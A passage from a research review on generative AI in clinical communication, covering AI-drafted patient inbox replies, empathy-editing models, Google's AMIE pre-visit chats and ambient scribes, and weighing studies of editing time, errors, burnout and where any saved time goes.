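*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earliest trials of AI-drafted replies, a five-week pilot at Stanford. The pilot covered 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology, according to *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*. Clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. They spent as much time as before reading and writing messages, but reported a lighter task load and less emotional exhaustion. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may take less mental effort than writing. However, they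 compared the pilot only with the period before it, so enthusiasm for a new tool could also explain the improvement.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) covers 122 physicians at UC San Diego, including a comparison group without AI drafts. Physicians with drafts spent longer reading messages, took just as long to reply, and sent significantly longer replies. Some valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point, while others found the tone too nice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo et al., 2025) notes that in the examples from the UC San Diego study, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance.

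Later studies found similar problems with time. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York used 19.4% of drafts. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never received a reply, which gave staff more text to look through. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians in a Dutch hospital used drafts more often, starting from them in 58% of cases. They wrote faster when they kept a substantial part of the draft, but they took longer between opening the message and acting on it, which cancelled out the gain.

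*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the largest study, which covers 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center. After the center introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024, patients waited 8.6% longer for a reply overall, but 29.5% less when the clinician used a draft. The 29.5% reduction probably overstates the tool's benefit, because clinicians choose when to use a draft and may do so mostly for easy messages. The study was observational, so it does not prove that the tool caused the overall delay.

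Clinicians did no less work after hours overall. AI drafts reduced the share of replies sent after hours by 3.67 percentage points when patients asked about test results during the day, but raised it by 4.52 points when patients wrote outside working hours. So the woman with the mammogram might get her answer at ten at night instead of on Thursday because a physician was working from home. These results changed with the definition of working hours, and the study did not measure burnout.

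Some of the work of editing AI-drafted messages has little to do with empathy. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of the changes physicians made to drafts. Messages that interpreted clinical findings each took the longest to edit, but scheduling corrections took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A model with access to the clinic's calendar might save more time than one that writes more sympathetically.

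Better models could also help. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages and preferred those from two systems run by the hospital to Epic's drafts, especially for completeness and empathy. They also thought the hospital systems' replies would need less editing, but nobody timed the editing. Some of those replies contained questionable clinical recommendations.

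### Why clinicians rewrite warm drafts

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) reported that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing a reply. It was based on *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the Dartmouth comparison in which models were empathic but often failed to ask follow-up questions. The researchers estimated the amount of editing but did not time anyone, and the hospital network did not allow them to use their models on live messages.

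The researchers instead compared models' drafts with replies that clinicians had written separately. Software matched the two texts sentence by sentence and estimated how much a clinician would have to delete and add to turn the draft into the reply. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with guidance on what good replies contain, covered 43% of what clinicians wrote, but clinicians would have had to delete about 80% of the text in its drafts. The researchers combined both measures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

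Clinicians also scored low on the same test, at 0.24, when the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from differences between clinicians, and a hospital that gave them all the same drafts would have trouble satisfying everyone.

The table shows how often replies contained certain kinds of content. The model figures are averages for three small models without special guidance or training.

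| Content | Clinicians' replies | Models' drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Medical planning | 19% | 82% |

The models' main fault was answering where clinicians would have asked questions. After training on examples that covered these themes, 29% of their drafts included questions about symptoms. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux felt constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

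Tim Burdick, a family physician and coauthor, reports that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will not help much until physicians have to change less than 30% of the text. But the share of text changed is only a rough guide to editing time, because deleting a paragraph is quicker than writing one. The team plans to measure editing time next.

### What a tired reviewer may miss

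The error in the nausea draft is also hard to catch, because a reviewer has to notice that a question is missing. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, makes the same point about omissions from notes. Human review does catch many errors, and in one study cited in that paper it cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But reviewers of such notes were present at the conversation, while a physician checking a draft reply may know only what the patient typed.

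Seegmiller and colleagues cite Joshua Biro and colleagues' 2025 study of primary care messages as evidence that AI drafts may contain clinically significant errors. If clinicians correct only some of the errors in a draft, the patient can receive the rest under a doctor's name.

Fatigue could make this worse. The Columbia results suggest that drafts move some checking into the evening, and the emergency doctors whose notes Hsu and colleagues' software flagged for signs of fatigue were also worse at choosing which patients to send for heart tests. Neither study tested whether tired physicians miss more errors in drafts. Researchers could test this safely in a simulated inbox by planting the same errors in drafts at the start and end of a shift and counting how many errors physicians catch.

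Physicians are most tempted to approve an AI draft quickly when it is fluent and kind. A clinic that adopts AI because it expects exhausted physicians to lose empathy therefore relies on those physicians to review the drafts attentively while they are exhausted.

### Editing a clinician's own words

A clinician can instead write the reply and ask a model to make it warmer. *From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh et al., 2026) tested this with 163 real messages from men who had had surgery for prostate cancer. The urology team's replies averaged 66 words. Four models revised them, following instructions to add empathy but keep the meaning and style.

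Two of the four models, Llama and Qwen, also judged which version was more empathic, and they chose the revision over the physician's original in more than 90% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence than patients' ratings would be, partly because a model may favour its own writing. The models' judgments agreed only moderately with those of three men who had undergone the same operation. Some revisions were less empathic because they removed a personal detail, such as a reference to an earlier conversation.

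To check the facts, the researchers broke each reply into separate medical statements. The originals contained 934. Gemini 2.5 Flash preserved 855 of them, losing about one for every two replies. The other three models preserved between 732 and 744, losing more than one per reply. All four also added statements with no basis in the physician's text. These made up roughly a tenth of the statements in Gemini's versions and 21% to 25% in the others'. The counting software was somewhat too strict. People who checked one model's results confirmed 73% of the losses and 84% of the additions.

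Two urologists reviewed that model's revisions and flagged 32 of the 163 for possible inventions or clinical inaccuracies. Thirteen recommended follow-up that the physician had not suggested, and 11 contained assumptions or errors. Others gave false reassurance, caused needless worry or offered unrequested advice. Messages with these problems can still sound caring. For example, telling a man to come in if he is at all worried may frighten him and lead to an appointment he does not need.

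When the researchers told Gemini to be "extremely" rather than ordinarily empathic, the share of its statements with a basis in the physician's original reply fell from 91% to 78%. Models also added proportionally more to short replies. This matters because a tired physician might write a correct but curt reply, which is the kind a hospital would most want a model to make warmer.

Gemini did better with stricter instructions, preserving 99% of the original facts, and 93% of its statements had a basis in the physician's reply. But this result comes from only 14 of the 163 messages in the sample, the ones with general medical questions. The other 149 required information from the patient's own record. The study also did not test the method in live use, so it can't show whether patients were better off or how long physicians took to check the revisions.

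### A chatbot before the appointment

Google's AMIE goes beyond drafting and questions patients itself. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. A hundred adults with urgent care appointments exchanged text messages with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms, summarised what it had understood and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss. Their clinicians could read the transcript and a summary before the visit. The analysis covers the 98 patients who attended their appointments.

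A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, if AMIE distressed the patient, or if the patient asked to end it. None of the 100 conversations met these criteria. That result is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be too high for a busy clinic without supervision.

Brodeur and colleagues describe three occasions when physicians stepped in without stopping the chat. One physician clarified symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

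Most patients rated the conversation favourably. On every item of one questionnaire, less than 10% of ratings were unfavourable, though more patients gave neutral answers about AMIE's honesty and about confidentiality. The 20 patients interviewed often called AMIE empathetic and said they felt understood. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and remained more positive than before, even after the appointment. Physicians who read the transcripts tended to rate the conversations more highly than patients did, which is another reason not to substitute clinicians' ratings for patients'.

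These patients knew they were talking to AI, so concealment does not explain the results. But they completed the questionnaire after a supervising physician had talked to them and corrected any errors, so some of their goodwill may be due to that physician. The study also had no comparison group, so a nurse, a good questionnaire or a different chatbot might have done as well.

The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and the study excluded people with mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English, and anyone without a computer. Halfway through, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the ratings cover both models combined.

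Clinicians found AMIE helpful for preparing in 75% of the 44 visits for which they had read its material and completed a survey. They had no chance to read it for 16 other visits. Some clinicians said in interviews that patients arrived with clearer accounts of their problem, which left more time for counselling and building rapport. This is encouraging, but the researchers interviewed only the ten clinicians who had seen the most patients and did not measure how they spent the time. A physician also had to watch each chat, so the study did not save labour overall.

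A simpler tool may bring some of the same benefit. Patients who received plain-language AI summaries before seeing a neurosurgeon reported better interactions, according to *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026).

### Taking notes so that the clinician can listen

An ambient scribe records a consultation, and a language model turns the recording into a draft note for the clinician to correct. The scribe does not write to the patient, but it could still affect empathy, because a doctor who is not typing can look at the patient while listening.

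A randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues compared two AI scribes with usual note-taking in outpatient visits (summarised in Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*). Both scribes improved some measures of burnout, but their effects on time were mixed and both made clinically significant mistakes. A separate quality improvement study found a modest reduction in median documentation time, but also longer notes (described in Wong, 2026, *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*). The next doctor may spend some of the time saved reading them.

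A reduction in burnout found in a randomised trial is better evidence than Garcia and colleagues' before-and-after result for draft replies, but it does not show that patients received more attention or empathy. Burnout and empathy are only weakly linked, so burnout scores could improve slightly without much change in a doctor's manner.

*Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers' emotional wellbeing*, a 2026 review, concludes that AI often replaces writing with checking, correcting and looking for omissions. That is one reason the wider evidence on AI documentation is mixed, and it applies to message drafts too. In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing.

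People may also overestimate how much time AI saves them. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 study of health workers, users of generative AI estimated that it saved them about 26 minutes of documentation a day. After adjustment for other differences, their documentation burden and emotional exhaustion were not significantly lower than non-users'. The results don't rule out a modest benefit, but they make self-reported savings a poor basis for hospital staffing plans.

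Having to check AI-written notes does not always cancel the gain in efficiency. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a non-randomised trial, physicians with AI improved their documentation efficiency nearly three times as much as those without it. They also revised notes slightly less often than before, although the difference from the comparison group could be due to chance.

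### Finding words for someone else's distress

AI can also suggest what a clinician or volunteer might say. *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) reports on research by Amit Goldenberg, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, into cognitive reappraisal, which means finding another way to see an upsetting event so that it hurts less. For example, someone whose friend forgot a promised birthday dinner might consider that the friend had a busy week and that the offer itself showed affection.

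Goldenberg's team asked ChatGPT-4 and human participants to write reappraisals of briefly described situations. The participants then rated other people's reappraisals and the AI's, and judged ChatGPT's more effective, empathic and novel than about 80% of those by humans. ChatGPT's advantage shrank when the researchers revealed which reappraisals came from AI.

The experiment used everyday social disappointments and did not test caregivers helping patients, despite the article's title. Many medical problems have no comforting alternative explanation. Goldenberg suggests using AI to help volunteers on grief and addiction hotlines, who sometimes freeze and end a conversation when it becomes too dark. Callers would still be talking to a volunteer, who could reject a suggestion that sounded glib. Whether AI would help volunteers or distract them while someone was crying still needs to be tested.

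### Where the saved time goes

The evidence so far is that AI often does not save clinicians a useful amount of time when it drafts replies to patients. Supporters and critics of clinical AI both assume that it will. Supporters hope that doctors will spend the saved time with patients, while critics expect managers to fill it with more patients and doctors to lose practice in empathy.

When AI does save time, the strongest support for the hopeful prediction is what the Boston clinicians said about having more room for counselling. Growing demand indirectly supports the pessimistic prediction. Patients sent far more messages in 2025 than in 2020 without making fewer office visits, and clinicians at Columbia used AI drafts to answer more late messages from home. Quicker replies may also encourage patients to write more. But none of these studies tracked whether clinics booked more appointments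 after introducing AI. A clinic with a long waiting list might reasonably do so, which would benefit patients who cannot get an appointment at all.

To see which prediction is right, researchers would need to record how long clinicians spend with each patient, how many patients they see and how many messages they answer, before and after a clinic adopts AI. CARE scores from those patients would show whether any extra time makes consultations feel more empathic. Existing studies mostly measure whether clinicians use the software, how quickly they reply or document, and how exhausted they feel.

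There is even less evidence on loss of skill. Shastry and Gray found that people put less effort into comforting others when they believed AI could do it, but the researchers did not follow clinicians over time. The UC San Diego examples suggest how skill might fade. Physicians rewrote the medical advice but left the kind phrases to the AI, which would give them less practice at expressing sympathy. At the rates of use in New York and Stanford, however, they would still write most of their replies themselves.

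Hospitals could limit this risk by having AI prompt clinicians instead of writing for them. Sarah Preum, who helped lead the Dartmouth study, suggests using AI to nudge doctors to show more understanding. The physician replying to the woman with the mammogram might see a note that she has asked whether she has cancer and that the reply does not mention her fear. The physician would still have to write the missing sentence, so this would save less time than an AI-written draft.
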